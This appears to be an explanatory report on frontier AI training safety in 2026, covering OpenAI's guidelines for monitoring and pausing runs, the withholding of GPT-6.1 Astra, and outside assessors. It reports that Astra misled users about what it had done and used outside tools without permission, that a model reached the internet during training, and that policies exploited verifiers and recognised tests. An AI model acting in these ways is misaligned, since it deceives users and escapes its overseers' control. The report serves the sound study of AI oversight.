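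OpenAI's containment advice includes having checkpoints from frontier runs attack the sandboxes, subject to a safety analysis. A weak attacker would make the defenses look better than they are, and verifier audits have the same problem. OpenAI also recommends storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, so that investigators can trust the record after an incident.

The newsletter thezvi lists further headings from the guidelines, including analysis of earlier runs, worst-case stress tests, the ability to roll back and pre-mortems, in which people assume that a project has failed and write down the likely reasons. A pre-mortem would suit a quality gate well, because a team that had written "the verifier accepts answers anywhere in the text" before training would know where to look when reward and re-score diverged.

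The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports OpenAI's proposed rules for approving a training run. Several senior managers review the safety case, including a research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. Performance reviews should hold the managers in charge of training accountable for the safety case and the response to incidents. Individual vetoes make it harder for a majority under deadline pressure to approve a run without enough scrutiny. They help less if all the reviewers read the same summary, since the reviewers will then miss the same things.

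The guidelines also call for developers to be able to trace every use of a misaligned model's output, such as training data or grades for other models. Rolling back one run doesn't repair a second run that learned from its output. Likewise, rolling back a policy that learned to exploit a verifier doesn't repair another model already fine-tuned on the policy's accepted answers.

An affected run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. That rule alone might not have stopped the September run, because someone acknowledged the alert after three minutes. A developer probably also needs the August rule, which covers this case better because it requires the teams to rule out a real violation, not just acknowledge the alert.

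Zvi objects that the guidelines don't count an attempt as an incident if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. Blocked attempts are also useful evidence for a quality gate. An exploit earns no reward when the verifier rejects it, but the number of attempts shows how often the policy would be rewarded if a later change to the verifier let the exploit through.

### Practices in force and aims

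IT之家 reports that OpenAI has begun putting the recommendations into practice, but doesn't give a date for each one. By November some of them were requirements. According to Raj, every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model also needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to the public. OpenAI still regards rigorous safety cases as a goal, so an approved one might not satisfy an aviation regulator.

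| OpenAI practice | Status | Threshold or time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of frontier reinforcement learning | In force; wider coverage since August | 30 minutes to alert (a target), 30 more to rule out a violation |
| Central halt of model output | In force since November | 35 seconds |
| Safety case for research jobs with agents | In force by November | Approval required; pass mark undisclosed |
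| Safety review between stages | In force by November | Approval required; pass mark undisclosed |
| Misalignment flags in decisions about a run | In use by December | Undisclosed |
| A veto for each senior reviewer | Recommended in September; rollout under way | One veto blocks the run |
| Automatic pause after an unanswered alert | Recommended in September; rollout under way | No figure in press accounts |
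| Blocking thresholds for test recognition | Recommended in September; rollout under way | No figure in press accounts |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation | Long-term aim | Not yet defined |

Nearly all the published numbers measure how fast OpenAI reacts. They don't show how much misbehavior it would tolerate before pausing, a threshold that is harder to choose and that other developers could learn the most from.

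### Misalignment flags during a run

In a December 3 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI says it tracks misalignment flags across the steps of a reinforcement learning run and uses them to inform investigations and help decide whether to continue, modify or pause the run. This is the clearest public statement that OpenAI considers trends within a run, as well as single incidents, when making such decisions. The post does not give a threshold, an example of a run that OpenAI paused this way, or a description of how the company separates a trend from noise.

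Noise is a serious problem here because the events can be rare. Suppose a monitor flags one rollout in 10,000 and each step has 512 rollouts, as R1-Zero's did. A flag then appears about once every 20 steps, and 400 steps produce about 20. If the true rate doubles, the next 400 steps produce about 40, and a simple comparison of the two counts gives:

z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) ≈ 2.6

Even a doubling of the flag rate would take hundreds of steps to confirm, though larger batches would shorten the wait. A single very serious flag shouldn't need statistical confirmation, so it makes sense to have one rule for the rate of minor flags and another that pauses the run after one severe event.

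In its post on monitoring training and internal use, OpenAI acknowledges that monitors miss some misbehavior, that changes in tasks and users make models harder to compare, and that blocking an action hides what the model would have done next. OpenAI doesn't specify in the post whether the monitors that flag misbehavior also affect the reward. If they do, a drop in flags is weaker evidence of good behavior.

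To compare models, OpenAI has each one continue the same set of de-identified conversations from real use. Like testing two checkpoints on the same questions, this prevents differences in the prompts from affecting the comparison. For tasks with tools, another model simulates the tools' responses, but the tested model may notice inconsistencies in the simulation and behave differently.

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better in it. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", roughly reasoning about what a test or grader rewards, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the test was more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often they misbehave. A gate that compares checkpoints can therefore rely on such a test more than a gate that requires misbehavior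 to stay below a fixed rate.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September it told the *Wall Street Journal* that it would not, and thezvi quotes the main findings. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had regressed in two areas from its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

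The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain told the *Journal* it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while having it push through obstacles.

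This resembles the loss of an ability that the reward ignores. If training rewarded finished tasks and rarely checked whether the agent had permission, the agent would become more persistent and could become less restrained. That explanation is a guess. The comparison was between two models, not two checkpoints of one run, so the training data or some other change could also be responsible. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause. Jain's published remarks include no scores, so outsiders can't judge the size of the regression or how far it exceeded the noise in the tests.

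OpenAI told the *Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training it paused in September. The decision to shelve the model worked as a promotion gate, which the model failed despite being more capable. OpenAI shelved only this version and hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision on CNBC as part of the normal course of business.

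Results from a held-out test of task completion alone would probably have supported releasing the model. OpenAI found the regression because it also tested for honesty and respect for permissions. Its December post says that the system cards for the later GPT-6.2 models cover both misleading users and exceeding permissions. Developers can check whether a repair has lasted by running the same tests on each new model.

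### Anthropic and the open-weight developers

Anthropic also slowed down in 2026, but at a different stage. It delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch. Because pretraining comes before reinforcement learning, the delay is not evidence of a faulty reward or a declining run.

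Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says the company uses safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards it needs and what the next round of safety training should cover. Test results therefore feed back into training between rounds, not between steps. Anthropic also warns that a claim that one model is safer than another is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. The same is true of a claim that a checkpoint has kept its quality.

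Technical reports on particular models tend to give more detail about the training itself. They describe cases where developers changed the training because of truncated answers, mixed languages or numerical errors, which are closer to the problems a quality gate is meant to catch.

| Case | What prompted the change | What the developer did | Figure published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Security breach; possible Critical cyber capability | Paused for two weeks; held back its largest run | No numerical restart threshold |
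| OpenAI, September 2026 | A model reached the internet during training | Paused its most capable models; abandoned one | Alert within 15 minutes; halt after about 2.5 hours |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results on alignment tests | Withheld the model; planned more training from the same base | No scores in press accounts |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Not security incidents, by its own account | Delayed pretraining | Six weeks |
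| DeepSeek, 7-billion-parameter experiment | Reasoning mixed languages | Added a reward for the target language | Share of words in that language |
| DeepSeek, scaling up to R1-Zero | Promising small-scale results | Moved to the larger model | Threshold undisclosed |
| Amazon, coding stage | Rollouts reached the token limit | Doubled the limit | 11% to 28% of rollouts before, under 0.1% after |
| LongCat-Next | Rollout and training programs disagreed | Filtered out the affected data | Per-token difference of 0.4 |

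The 0.4 in the last row is a cutoff for counting bad data, not a level at which the developers promised to pause. The Amazon figures come from a problem the team noticed and fixed. Such numbers can help someone plan a run, but they come from decisions that worked out, and developers have less reason to publish the ones that didn't. Readers therefore can't use them to estimate how often large runs decline or how many of those declines developers catch.

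Releasing model weights can make up for some of what a report leaves out. Wu and colleagues could test Qwen models for memorized questions without access to the training data, and Yoon and colleagues could compare OLMo 3 models from before and after RLVR. Neither test required the developer to have noticed the problem. Publishing the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning along with the final one is probably among the most useful disclosures an open-weight developer can make.

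### Common standards and outside assessors

OpenAI complains that it has to accept the disadvantages of pausing without knowing whether its competitors apply similar standards. To address this, InfoCom reports, OpenAI proposes that companies agree on capability limits and be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross one. The criteria for the first limit would focus on how well developers can monitor a model.

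OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. A model could therefore become much more capable during RLVR without approaching a limit set by perplexity alone. OpenAI has published its own models' perplexity over time, but the values come from its internal code and outsiders can't check them.

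Outsiders may learn more through direct access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will work partly on monitoring and debugging training runs.

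Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims, one of which is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. To assess that claim, the team will receive flagged behaviors and records of interventions during training, so it could check whether OpenAI's decisions to continue or pause followed the evidence. Those records would also help answer questions about quality, although the assessment is about subversion.

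Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how any removals limit what readers can judge. Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.
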